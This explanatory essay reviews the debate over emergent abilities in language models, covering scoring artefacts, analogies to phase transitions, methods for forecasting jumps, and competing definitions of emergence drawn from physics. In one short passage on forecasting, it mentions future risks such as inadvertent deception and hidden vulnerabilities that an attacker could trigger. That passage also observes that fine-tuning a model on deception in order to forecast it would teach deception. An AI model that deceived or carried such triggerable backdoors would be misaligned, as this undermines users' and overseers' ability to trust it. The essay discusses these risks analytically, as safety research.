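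But the exchange would happen even if every word were an independent draw. If each word is correct with probability q, the number of correct words in a 21-word window has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so D, the variance divided by the mean, is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. When q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, D falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. D therefore mostly reflects the share of correct words. Word length has a related problem, because a word counts only if all its letters form a real word. This is exact match applied to letters, and it delays long words more than short ones.

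Several measures briefly got worse before the model settled, and this still needs an explanation. Hong and Hong compare it to a body crossing a barrier between two stable states. That is a reasonable hypothesis for a first-order transition, but they studied only one model size, so they could not test whether the change sharpens as models grow. They list that test as future work.

### Is scale a control variable?

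In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell doubt the comparison with physics. They write that nobody has clearly shown that abilities have phases. Water has a liquid phase and a gas phase, each with its own density and response to pressure, and physicists can describe each one without mentioning boiling. "Fails at addition" and "adds correctly" describe scores. To show that they are phases, researchers would have to find a corresponding difference in the network's organisation.

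The attention patterns in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment are a modest step towards the internal reorganisation that the wider claims require, because the change inside the network is visible and causes the change in behaviour. But each pattern concerns a single narrow skill and leaves the rest of the model much as it was. Krakauer and colleagues themselves point to a possible case of such reorganisation, a study in which a sudden drop in loss came together with new internal structure for syntax.

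Their other objection is that temperature is a single number, while scale is "a high-dimensional complex quantity". Scale includes the training text, whose tokens depend on one another, and millions or billions of parameters that change during training. Plotting a score against compute reduces all of this to one number.

This objection is serious but not fatal, because water also has more than one control variable. Its boiling point depends on pressure, so physicists hold the pressure fixed or draw a diagram with an axis for each variable. Brown and colleagues similarly trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. Du and colleagues' results suggest that, for a given collection of text, model size and training time affect scores largely through one number, the loss. The composition of the text is harder to reduce to a number, though, and models trained on two collections of equal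 length may learn very different things.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes the composition of the training data with one number, r, the share of fact-dense synthetic biographies mixed into ordinary web text. With r fixed, accuracy on questions about the biographies stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose quickly to above 60%. A higher r lowered the critical size. With model size fixed at 70 million parameters, accuracy also changed sharply at a critical r. Below that share, according to Berti and colleagues, the models memorised almost nothing even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transitions also appear in the loss on held-out text.

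The paper's explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it lowers the loss most. A simplified version of the argument, with made-up formulas, shows how this creates a threshold. Let a model with m units of capacity have a loss of A × m^(−a) on web text, and let each unit that it uses for facts lower the loss on biographies by a fixed amount c. The next unit lowers the overall loss by (1 − r) × a × A × m^(−a−1) if it goes to web text and by r × c if it goes to facts. Web text pays better at first, and its returns diminish. Facts start to pay when the two are equal, at

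m = [(1 − r) × a × A / (r × c)]^(1/(a+1))

Doubling r from 10% to 20% reduces (1 − r)/r from 9 to 4. With a = 0.5, the critical size falls by about 42%. Below that size the best model learns no facts, and above it all extra capacity goes to facts until none are left to learn. The corner in the curve is sharp at any size, without an infinite limit, because it is where the best use of a budget changes. A household's spending on wine has the same kind of corner if the household buys none until its income passes a certain level. A corner under a smooth metric is therefore not enough to establish a phase transition.

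### An experiment that could show sharpening

A scaling curve has size on its horizontal axis, whereas in physics, as in Huberman and Hogg's networks, size only sharpens the response to some other variable. If the number of parameters is the control variable, no variable is left to serve as the system size, N, so even a steep plot of scores against parameters can't show sharpening.

The remedy is to fix several model sizes and vary something else, such as the share of relevant text or the length of training. Each setting would need many seeds, all scored with the same continuous measure. Each size would then have a curve for the share of successful runs. The curve's width is the range over which that share goes from 10% to 90%, relative to the midpoint. For a perceptron with N weights, this range is about 3.6/√N examples per weight, so it shrinks tenfold when N grows a hundredfold. If the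 width for language models also shrank steadily with size, that would support the phase-transition reading. If only the midpoint moved, the threshold would depend on size but would not be a transition in the physicist's sense.

Several of the experiments above come close to this design. Between them, they varied data length, data mixture and seeds at more than one model size, and the main reported trend is that thresholds move. Zhao and colleagues' larger Qwen model also split into two groups, but at much lower shares of MMLU text than the smaller one. Baherwani and colleagues' larger models learned earlier. The data-mixing study found its transition in r again at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that the transition narrows. A proper measurement would need a fine grid of settings. Four sizes, fifteen settings and twenty seeds would take 1,200 training runs, which is feasible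 for models of a few million parameters but far too expensive at the sizes where the 2022 jumps appeared.

The perceptron gets more examples as it gains weights, so the number of examples per weight stays the same. A language test, however, keeps the same difficulty as the model grows. To get a comparable limit, researchers might have to enlarge the task along with the model. Baherwani and colleagues enlarged the task but not the network. When they lengthened the sequences that the network had to read in another artificial task, learning went from smooth to abrupt, but the number of sequences in each training step fell at the same time.

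Grokking may be the most promising place to look for such jumps. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Hong and Hong describe a theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which a two-layer network learning modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) has two competing states, memorising and following the rule. As training conditions change, the less stable state becomes the more stable one. The theory predicts mixed states and hysteresis, meaning that the switch happens at a different point depending on the direction of the change. Both are marks of a first-order transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) treats the question of whether grokking is a phase transition as one that measurements at different sizes can decide. If it is one, that would still be a finding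 about networks that learn one narrow rule, and researchers would have to repeat the test on the mixed text and broad exams behind the claims about language models.

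## Two meanings of "cannot be predicted"

Wei and colleagues and Anderson both deny that one can get from the small to the large by simple extrapolation. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model's score cannot be predicted from the scores of smaller models, while Anderson argues that nobody can, in practice, work out the behaviour of a whole body from the laws that govern its parts. The claims sound most alike where Anderson rejects extrapolating from "a few particles", because a few particles are parts of a large body and also a tiny body themselves, but a small language model is not a part of a large one.

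Either claim can hold without the other. Developers can forecast a large model's pre-training loss from small models, but they fit the scaling law's constants to data rather than deriving them from the network's design. Conversely, physicists can calculate the critical mass of uranium, but someone who only watched for explosions would see none in small lumps and would have nothing to extrapolate from.

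How hard the threshold is to predict also depends on what the observer measures. In the branching model described earlier, the average total A is 1/(1 − z), so 1/A falls steadily to zero as z rises to one. Someone who measured A in several small lumps could extend that trend to estimate the critical amount without knowing any nuclear physics.

### Superconductivity before and after its explanation

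A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough. The resistance of an ordinary metal falls gradually as the metal cools, so extending the curve from higher temperatures would not have shown that some metals suddenly lose all resistance. Once experimenters had measured the temperature at which a metal changes, they could predict that the next sample would change at the same temperature. Explaining the change took far longer, thirty years by Anderson's count after the necessary laws were discovered.

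After physicists explained superconductivity, Anderson continued to use it as an example, calling it the most spectacular case of broken symmetry in ordinary large bodies. It remained a case of more being different because physicists had needed a new concept to understand it, and they still need that concept.

McKenzie calls BCS, the successful theory of superconductivity, a "post-diction" because its inventors knew from experiments what they had to explain. He distinguishes this from deducing a property solely from the parts and their interactions. Experimenters also found most other new states of matter, including superfluid helium, antiferromagnets and quasicrystals, before any theorist had predicted them. The exceptions include Bose–Einstein condensation in dilute gases and the hexatic phase in two dimensions. In every successful prediction that McKenzie lists, the theorists worked from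 a simplified description with few ingredients, not from the full equations for a material with a specific chemical composition.

So Anderson's claim could be refuted. If a computer could routinely derive superconductivity from the equations for electrons and nuclei, with no hints from experiment, superconductivity would be much weaker evidence for the claim. An explanation found with the help of experiments does not weaken that evidence.

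Physicists disagree about whether such a derivation is strictly impossible or only too hard. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, take the second view. Nuclear physicists like them describe nuclei in terms of protons and neutrons, not the quarks and gluons inside them. The resulting theory contains constants that physicists can fit to measurements, and with large computers it handles nuclei of up to about 50 particles. Luu and Meißner hold that anything this theory predicts also follows in principle from the theory of quarks, although deducing it may be impossible in practice.

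In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) defend a stronger position than Anderson's argument requires. They prove that for an infinite lattice of up-or-down atoms, a relative of the model magnet above, many large-scale properties cannot in general be derived from the microscopic description. The proof does not rule out deriving those properties in particular cases, and real magnets are finite.

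On either view, higher-level concepts make new predictions possible. Anderson thought that Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered his effect, a form of quantum interference between superconductors, without understanding their broken symmetry. Krakauer and colleagues describe emergence as a reorganisation that supports a new description, one that leaves out details "not essential to predicting the future of a system". They treat successful prediction at the higher level as a sign of emergence, whereas for Wei and colleagues an ability that could be forecast from smaller models would not be emergent.

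Their criterion therefore depends partly on the forecaster. McKenzie points out that surprise is subjective. Anderson made the same point by imagining an intelligent gas on Jupiter that might find ordinary crystals more baffling than superfluid helium.

### The Word in Context forecast

Wei and colleagues use Word in Context as a historical case to show that the surprise was real. With one example in its prompt, GPT-3 scored at chance on this test at every size. With several examples it reached about 55% on a development set, but the improvement did not seem to come from scale and disappeared on the official test. A forecaster extending the curve would have predicted that the next model would also score at chance.

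GPT-3's developers suggested a model that reads in both directions, which was a kind of forecast based on the network's design rather than on extending the curve of its scores. Google then scaled PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, using about eight times the training compute, and its score jumped without the suggested change. Because the two PaLM models come from one family, comparing them isolates the effect of scale better than comparing PaLM with GPT-3. This does not prove the developers wrong, because a model of GPT-3's size that read in both directions might also have passed.

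If someone had forecast PaLM's result from smaller models, the ability would not have met Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, even though PaLM and its score would have been the same. Read literally, their definition excludes only abilities that can be predicted by "simply extrapolating" the performance of smaller models. An ability forecast by a more sophisticated method would then still count as emergent, but the term would mean only that the easiest forecasting method fails.

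### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

Hu and colleagues' forecasting method does not work on multiple-choice tests. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found one that does. They asked whether one can tell, using only models that score at chance on a task, how good a model must be before it starts to succeed. They described the scaling curve as a flat line with a bend:

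score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task makes the rise begin in weaker models, at a higher loss, and more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with the formula

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They then extended the formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that k is 0.1, α is 1 and C is 1.7. The rise begins at a loss of 2.39 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and at 2.16 after 100. For a prompt with five examples, the formula gives 1.86, which no model has to have reached yet.

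They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. For MMLU and GSM8K's word problems, the forecasts worked from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability first appeared. For the other two tests, on common-sense questions and grammar, the forecasts needed models trained with about half the compute at which it appeared.

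A margin of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored 0.16% at best. They predicted that scores would begin to rise at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 corresponds to a 4.6-fold increase in parameters, then 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold increase at that scale. They could not check this forecast, which applies only to a larger model trained on the same kind of data.

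The larger models were also known in advance to succeed on the four checked tests, so the experiment does not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a skill it already has.

Scores are much easier to forecast once they have risen above their floor. OpenAI reported predicting such scores for GPT-4 from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI still found some emergent abilities unpredictable. They also describe a study in which Ye and colleagues trained a small network on past BIG-Bench results. The network predicted scores very well for familiar combinations of model and task but less well for new ones. Emergent tasks were harder to predict than others, but could still be predicted to some extent.

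Work from 2025 has mostly refined what to extrapolate. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups the tasks in a test by how small models' scores change with size, and fits each group separately because a single curve fits a mix of easy and hard tasks poorly. According to Berti and colleagues, the data-mixing study described earlier also shows that the frequency a fact needs in the training text before a model learns it falls as M^−(α+1), where M is the model's size and α is the exponent in the scaling law for web text. If α is 0.5, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 32 times as rare.

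Other results from the same year show how a forecast based on loss can fail. The two models mentioned earlier, with equal perplexity but different abilities, come from an experiment that Berti and colleagues attribute to Elhady and colleagues, who continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque. One version was trained only on Basque, and the other on Basque with 20% English. Only the version with English gained eight points on Basque tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. The other had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which could not be seen from its loss on Basque.

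### Warnings inside a single training run

Scaling curves compare finished models, whereas Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when an ability would appear during one training run. The ability was induction, in which a model continues a sequence correctly because the same sequence occurred earlier in the text, much as in Baherwani and colleagues' counting task. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, after an attention head in the first layer had learned to attend to the previous token.

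The runs gained induction in almost the same order as they developed this head (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The head's median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but had a lead time of only 50 steps. So a high correlation alone does not show that a signal can forecast an ability, because a signal that changes at the same moment will also correlate with it.

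Howe then published the forecasting rule before training new models to test it. On a wider model, induction appeared within the predicted 300-step interval in all ten runs, and on a new artificial language in nine out of ten. The rule failed in a third language, built so that attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. In ten runs where the model could not learn induction, the head formed anyway and the rule gave a false alarm each time. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's output removed all the false alarms.

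The interval between warning and ability also changed with the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Halving the rate more than doubled the interval. The ratio between the two steps stayed nearly constant, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came. This revised rule held in a further test on five new runs.

This forecast comes closer to Anderson's question than the others, since it predicts a behaviour of the whole model from one of its parts. But researchers had learned what the head does by taking apart models that already had the ability. Anderson expected this kind of analysis to be fruitful, but it helps only with abilities that somebody has already seen. Howe accepts that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Large developers also have only one training run of each model, and no runs in which they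 deliberately blocked the ability.

### What survives of Steinhardt's warning

Steinhardt argued that trends break more and more often, so extending them to predict the future is self-defeating. He concluded that developers should expect future systems to fail in strange ways that present ones do not, and should start preparing. He offered to bet on more sudden changes.

The forecasting studies weaken the first step of this argument. A score can jump while the loss falls smoothly and fine-tuned small models improve in a regular way, so a break in one trend may be quite predictable from another. Steinhardt partly allowed for this, writing that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far. The studies also apply to only some of his four breaks. Two of the breaks came from cheaper storage and faster hardware, and no experiment on small models tests whether anyone could have foreseen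 those changes.

Forecasts of grokking, another of the four, can be fragile. In Howe's experiments, on runs like those used to tune it, the best forecaster gave warning with 60% of the time before grokking still left. Most of this warning time disappeared when Howe changed the training method in a way that shifted when grokking occurred. Developers change their training methods between generations of models, so a warning system tuned on one generation may fail on the next.

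Steinhardt's advice to prepare for new risks holds up better than the prediction that trends will break more often. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if researchers could identify the loss at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear, developers could run controlled tests for them when a model reached that loss. Such forecasts would make the advice easier to follow. However, the Basque experiment suggests that loss alone would not be a safe guide. The warning might also come late, since a forecast reaching four times GPT-3's compute would have covered only part of the eightfold gap in compute within which PaLM learned Word in Context.

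Each of these methods also requires somebody to name the ability first. Wei and colleagues also use "unpredictable" more loosely, to mean that developers do not explicitly train models on these tasks and do not know the full range of tasks a model can do. The risks they list for future models include inadvertent deception and hidden vulnerabilities that an attacker could trigger. To fine-tune a small model on deception, a forecaster must first decide what counts as an example, and would then be teaching the model to deceive. Fine-tuning cannot be used to forecast a danger that nobody has thought of, because nobody would know what examples to train on.

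## Whether emergence needs a jump at all

The disputes over scoring rules, phase transitions and forecasts are mostly about how steep a curve of scores is and whether anyone could have predicted it. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, think that no such curve can settle whether an ability is emergent. They use an older scientific meaning of the word, in which a system shows emergence if a new and simpler description predicts what it does. An ability could therefore be emergent even if it improved smoothly, and a sudden jump would not be enough to make it emergent. CSET also separates the two meanings, and notes that neural networks inherently involve emergence in the older sense because their internal properties are hard to predict from individual parameters.

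### Coarse-grained variables and effective theories

Krakauer and colleagues take "different" in Anderson's title to mean new variables and the rules that govern them. Once enough parts come together, scientists can describe the whole with coarse-grained variables, each of which summarises many parts. A theory that predicts a system from such variables alone is called an effective theory.

Their main example is fluid dynamics. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full description needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its momentum, about 1.5 × 10²³ in all. An engineer studying airflow around a wing ignores the molecules and treats the air as a continuous substance with a density, a pressure and a velocity at every point. A simulation that divides the litre into a million cells, with five numbers for each, tracks only five million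 numbers.

The summary must be good enough to predict with, and Krakauer and colleagues express this by saying that coarse-grained variables "screen off" the detail below them. Let M be the coarse-grained variables, X the full microscopic state and Y whatever one wants to predict. Then M screens off X if

P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | M)

In other words, someone who already knows M learns nothing more about Y by looking at X. Addition is a small example. The last two digits of two three-digit numbers can combine in 10,000 ways, but to work out the hundreds in the sum, all one needs to know about them is whether they produce a carry. They do in 4,950 of the combinations and don't in the other 5,050. The carry is a coarse-grained variable with two values, and it screens off the digits to its right.

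This account doesn't require a jump, as Krakauer and colleagues say explicitly. Fluid dynamics begins to apply gradually, not at a particular number of molecules. In a region of thin gas that holds N molecules on average, the number typically fluctuates by a fraction 1/√N, which is 10% for a hundred molecules and 0.1% for a million. Density therefore becomes a better variable as the region grows. Anderson's sugar molecules acquire a permanent handedness in much the same way.

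This reading is closer to Anderson than the formula about quantity becoming quality, since he said each level needs new concepts and generalisations. But it leaves out his claim that nobody can easily derive these from the level below. Fluid dynamics clearly counts as emergent on this reading, but it gives that claim little support, because physicists can derive its equations for a thin gas from the collisions between molecules.

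The formula also needs a limit on what counts as M. In a standard language model, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last layer's activity at the last position in the text. That activity therefore screens off everything before it in every model, whether or not the model can do anything interesting. To exclude such cases, M has to be much smaller than what it replaces and has to explain behaviour across many inputs. Krakauer and colleagues ask for compression but don't say how much is enough.

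### A program that lacks its last part

Krakauer and colleagues use an imagined program that works only once it is complete to show that a jump in performance is not enough for emergence. Suppose a routine adds numbers column by column. One part adds two digits, another records the carry, and a control loop repeats both steps for each column. Without the loop, the program adds only the last column and fails on every three-digit sum. Adding the loop raises its score from zero to 100% but introduces no new variable, since the carry was already there. If a neural network assembles an internal program piece by piece, its score could jump for the same reason.

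Baherwani and colleagues' artificial task has this structure, because the loss falls only once a network has found all three relevant digits. But the trained network does use a new variable, whether the three digits add up to an even or an odd number, which reduces eight combinations to two. So a jump is not evidence of emergence in this sense, though a system that has jumped may still show it.

In physics, an abrupt change need not produce anything qualitatively new, and new properties can appear gradually. McKenzie points out that a liquid's density drops abruptly when it boils, yet he sees no qualitative difference between liquid and gas. Raising the pressure on liquid water above about 218 atmospheres, heating it past 374 °C and then letting the pressure fall again turns it into a gas, with every property changing smoothly. Glasses and spin ices (magnets whose atoms settle into a constrained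 but disordered pattern) acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and they say that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- scaling, in which adding parts produces an organisation that allows a new and shorter description
- criticality, a rapid change after which a new organisation allows a new description
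- compression, in which a system makes use of compact internal representations
- novel bases, a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- generalisation, in which abilities learned on one task solve different ones

Criticality is on the paper's list, but an abrupt change counts only if it leads to a new description. The wording on generalisation is looser, because a model could solve unfamiliar tasks without anyone having found a coarse-grained variable inside it. Elsewhere the paper requires at least such a variable, and it applies this stricter standard to language models.

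### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Physics and chemistry mostly deal with what Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" systems, in which many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex order. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems. They extract facts and rules from a complex environment, and learning or evolution adjusts their parts individually.

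The atoms in quartz contain no instructions for making a voltage, so the effect must come from how they interact. Training, by contrast, adjusted each of GPT-3's parameters individually, using text written largely by people who could already do the tasks researchers later tested it on. A good score might mean that the network has formed a compact internal model of the task, or that it has absorbed a great many answers and procedures one by one. Since both could produce the same score, the authors want evidence from inside the network.

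They also suggest that language may work like a programming language, so that training on text "programs" a model to do arithmetic and much else, or that text may already be a compressed description of the world. The more information the text contains, the less remarkable it is that a model trained on it has an ability. In the extreme case, the model's parameters would match every regularity in its data without any simpler model forming inside it.

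Knowledge-in systems can still be emergent. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, lines up with them and stays near them, and the whole flock steers around obstacles. Another example is the neural network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, which recovers a complete stored pattern from a damaged copy. McKenzie reproduces a diagram that shows when it succeeds using only two variables, the amount of noise and the number of stored patterns divided by the number of units. Above a ratio of 0.14, the network returns spurious patterns, so a network of 1,000 units can hold about 140. Krakauer and colleagues ask for both a local mechanism and a higher-level description before anyone calls a knowledge-in system emergent, and here researchers know both.

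Their distinction is hard to apply to engineered systems. All working software screens off the details of the hardware, as they acknowledge, yet people rarely call software emergent because somebody designed it. On that view, emergence depends partly on a system's history. Two networks with identical parameters, one written by hand and one trained, could then differ in whether their abilities are emergent, even though the same variables would predict the abilities of both.

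McKenzie describes a similar contrast. Atoms in a crystal arrange themselves in a regular pattern, while atoms held in a lattice of laser light follow a pattern that a physicist imposed. He says self-organisation often accompanies emergence, but he leaves it out of the definition. That seems the better choice if the question is whether a new description works. A system's history matters more to the question of how surprising its abilities are.

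A model's outputs can also give some evidence about how it computes. GPT-3's frequent failures to carry a one suggest that it calculates in columns, but they cannot show whether a single variable inside the network acts as the carry.

### The Othello case and other candidates

Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Inside the model they found a representation of the board, which it had never been shown. Krakauer and colleagues count this as a possible case of emergence through compression. The study did not examine scale, so the question of a jump did not arise.

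The board fits the definition of a coarse-grained variable well. Many different orders of play lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. A network that tracks these two things can discard the order of play.

A later study argued that the supposed board model amounted to a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb that each work in certain situations, with no general procedure for updating the board. This weakens the claim that the network is compact, but it does not by itself refute the claim that the network uses a board. Hundreds of clumsy rules could fill in the squares correctly, and if the network then chose its moves from those squares alone, everything else would still affect the moves only through the board. The rebuttal would succeed if the rules produced the moves directly and the board were only a by-product.

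Researchers can decide between these possibilities by altering only the internal board and checking whether the predicted moves change to match. Krakauer and colleagues are inconsistent about the existing evidence. They first call the representations "causally relevant", then say there was only weak evidence that the board caused the predictions. They conclude that nobody can yet be certain this is an emergent ability.

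Krakauer and colleagues are more confident about an image-processing network studied by Guth and Ménard, whose work was still in preparation in 2025. As some networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. This pattern alone is weak evidence of emergence, since simple methods such as fitting a straight line can show it too. But Guth and Ménard found that at the peak of the error, the statistical pattern of the network's weights also changed, from an exponential form to one with no characteristic scale. Krakauer and colleagues call this an emergent capability because the internal change accompanies better performance. Their candidate for an emergent capability in language models comes from the syntax study mentioned earlier.

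Other evidence points the other way. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts, and apparently needed an enormous causal diagram to describe it faithfully. If such complexity is typical, many abilities may have no short description. Several abilities described as emergent also turned out to be fragile when researchers changed the test.

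Berti and colleagues turn the demand for internal evidence into three questions. Does a small circuit track the ability? Does changing the circuit change the behaviour? Does the circuit screen off the weights, so that once the circuit is known, the weights add nothing to predictions of the behaviour? They report that most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue have not been tested this way, but they describe a few studies that partly meet the standard.

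The best-developed example is by Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied how language models complete abstract patterns. Given "cat, dog, cat" and "sun, moon, sun", a model should complete "tree, rock" with "tree". Some attention heads in the early layers replace each word with a variable, A or B, for its role in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of As and Bs, and later heads turn the predicted variable back into a word. A simple decoder could read the variable from the network with more than 98% accuracy, even on words it had never seen. The variable therefore leaves out which words the prompt contains, as a coarse-grained variable should.

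Yang and colleagues found the same arrangement in three model families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust heads of the first kind and did poorly at the task. The mechanism may therefore need a minimum scale, although GPT-2 also had different training data. The researchers confirmed the heads' role by intervening on them, which answers the question about causes well. This does not show that the variable screens off all the weights, because the rest of the network might still contribute.

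Chen and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic, where the best-known jumps occur, and found that models add numbers digit by digit and store partial results in their internal states, with an important change around the tenth layer. The stored results become less reliable for longer sums, possibly because information is lost during the computation. A stored partial result could serve as a carry, but the study does not establish whether such states first appear at the model sizes where scores jump.

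Baherwani and colleagues come closest to linking a jump to its internal cause, by transplanting attention patterns between checkpoints. They suggest that larger models may gain abilities sooner because they learn such patterns more efficiently. The patterns are far smaller than the whole network, but they work only with the rest of the trained model.

Krakauer and colleagues set a still higher standard for what they call emergent intelligence, the use of coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems efficiently. A physicist can extend the inverse-square law from gravity to electricity and sound, whereas a calculator has many capabilities but cannot turn one of its methods into another. In one experiment they describe, monkeys and people learned two sets of associations by trial and error and developed the same pattern of activity across a group of brain cells, but people could also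 acquire that pattern within minutes from a spoken instruction. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. A written instruction does immediately change what a language model does, but a comparable result would require showing that the instruction sets up the same internal structure as long training. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) takes up the distinction between capability and intelligence, and presents general machine intelligence as "an archipelago of experts".

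### Two test cases for rival definitions

Two imaginary families of models show where the definitions differ. In the first, small models memorise some three-digit sums, and each larger model uses an internal carry on a greater share of problems. Accuracy rises by a few points at a time. In the second, no model has a carry, but the largest one's training text includes a table of all 810,000 possible sums, which it memorises. Accuracy jumps from near zero to 100%, and the loss on those sums falls just as suddenly. The first family's method, column addition, needs only 200 cases (ten digits by ten, with and without a carry), so it is a far shorter description of addition than the table.

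Under Wei and colleagues' stricter description, the memorised table would be emergent, because its performance stays near chance and then rises sharply, but the steadily improving family would not. Krakauer and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in both cases.

McKenzie's definition of emergence requires only that the individual parts lack the property, though he excludes simple sums such as mass. No single unit of a neural network can add three-digit numbers, so both imaginary families have an emergent ability, and so would a tiny model that could add only 1 and 1. McKenzie also mentions an alternative definition, under which a property is emergent if the system would lack it when its parts were in random states. A network with random parameters can't add, so addition is emergent under this definition too.

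When McKenzie discusses language models, however, he compares large models with small ones and links chance-level performance to a random configuration. Neither fits his definitions, because a small model is not a part of a large one, and a model that guesses on an arithmetic test may still write fluent English, which a randomly configured network cannot. His review, revised in July 2026, summarises Krakauer and colleagues' view but still defines emergence by novelty.

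The philosopher Vladimír Havlík, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, would also accept both families. His criterion is that nobody can derive a network's abilities analytically from the behaviour of its neurons, although each neuron performs only simple arithmetic. He borrows Mark Bedau's idea of "underivability except by simulation", which means that the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it (for a neural network, to train it). One reason is that training is sensitive to starting values. In experiments, changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as choosing all the weights afresh.

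Havlík has a strong argument against definitions that depend on scale. If developers had built only very large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail and there would be no jumps to discuss, but the abilities would still exist and need explaining. He also rejects the claim by Lu and colleagues (2024) that apparent emergence comes from examples in the prompt. They had tested four model families on 22 tasks without such examples and found performance barely better than guessing on all but two. Havlík replies that a prompt is an input like any other and is only a pattern of activity inside the network, so one cannot credit the ability to the prompt instead of the model.

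Underivability cannot distinguish one ability from another, though, because a network's particular mistakes are just as hard to derive from its neurons as its successes. Sensitivity to the starting weights is also compatible with regularity at a higher level, since networks with different starting weights usually end up with similar losses. Krakauer and colleagues are looking for such regularities, whereas Havlík's criterion does not require finding one.

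Krakauer and colleagues criticised the 2025 version of Berti and colleagues' survey by name for losing sight of effective theories. In the 2026 revision, Berti and colleagues adopt their critics' test, by which an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compressed internal mechanism explains it. By that test, the steadily improving family is the better case of emergence. Yet they still write that Anderson's definition "holds true in the LLM era", particularly as models gain parameters, and still describe emergent abilities as appearing abruptly. If Anderson's definition requires a new description with its own effective laws, nobody can say that it holds for language models in general while most of the abilities remain untested.

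Their survey also includes a real example that resembles the first family. Dong and colleagues found that before a model writes the first word of an answer, its internal state already encodes features of the whole answer, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps. Simple decoders could read these features in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, improving only weakly with model size, and they predicted the features better than the models did when asked. These results show no threshold, so under Wei and colleagues' approach they would not count as emergent. However, reading a feature from a network does not show that the network uses it, so the finding meets only part of the stricter test.

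In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola classify emergence by how descriptions of a system at two levels relate as the system changes over time, including whether the higher level adds elements that the lower one lacks. They don't rely on novelty or surprise. Under their approach, the relation to study is the one between the carry and the network that computes it. A leap in a score can't be classified this way until someone supplies a second level of description.

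*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, arguing that emergence is not a reliable scientific concept if it comes and goes with the choice of metric. It reserves the word for global order that grows spontaneously from local interaction, and requires a single local rule that a system applies repeatedly until it settles. A network with a fixed number of layers fails this condition because its design sets the number of rounds in advance. Ordinary language models have a fixed number of layers, and their attention also links distant words directly, so neither imaginary family would qualify if its members were ordinary language models.

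| Definition | Smooth gain with a new internal variable | Sharp gain without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, stricter description | Not emergent | Emergent |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Emergent, if the variable screens off detail | Not emergent |
| Berti and colleagues, 2026 test | Emergent, with the same condition | Unconvincing |
| McKenzie | Emergent | Emergent |
| Havlík | Emergent | Emergent |
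| Carroll and Parola | Depends on how the two levels relate | Nothing to classify yet |
| *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* | Not emergent in an ordinary language model | Not emergent in an ordinary language model |

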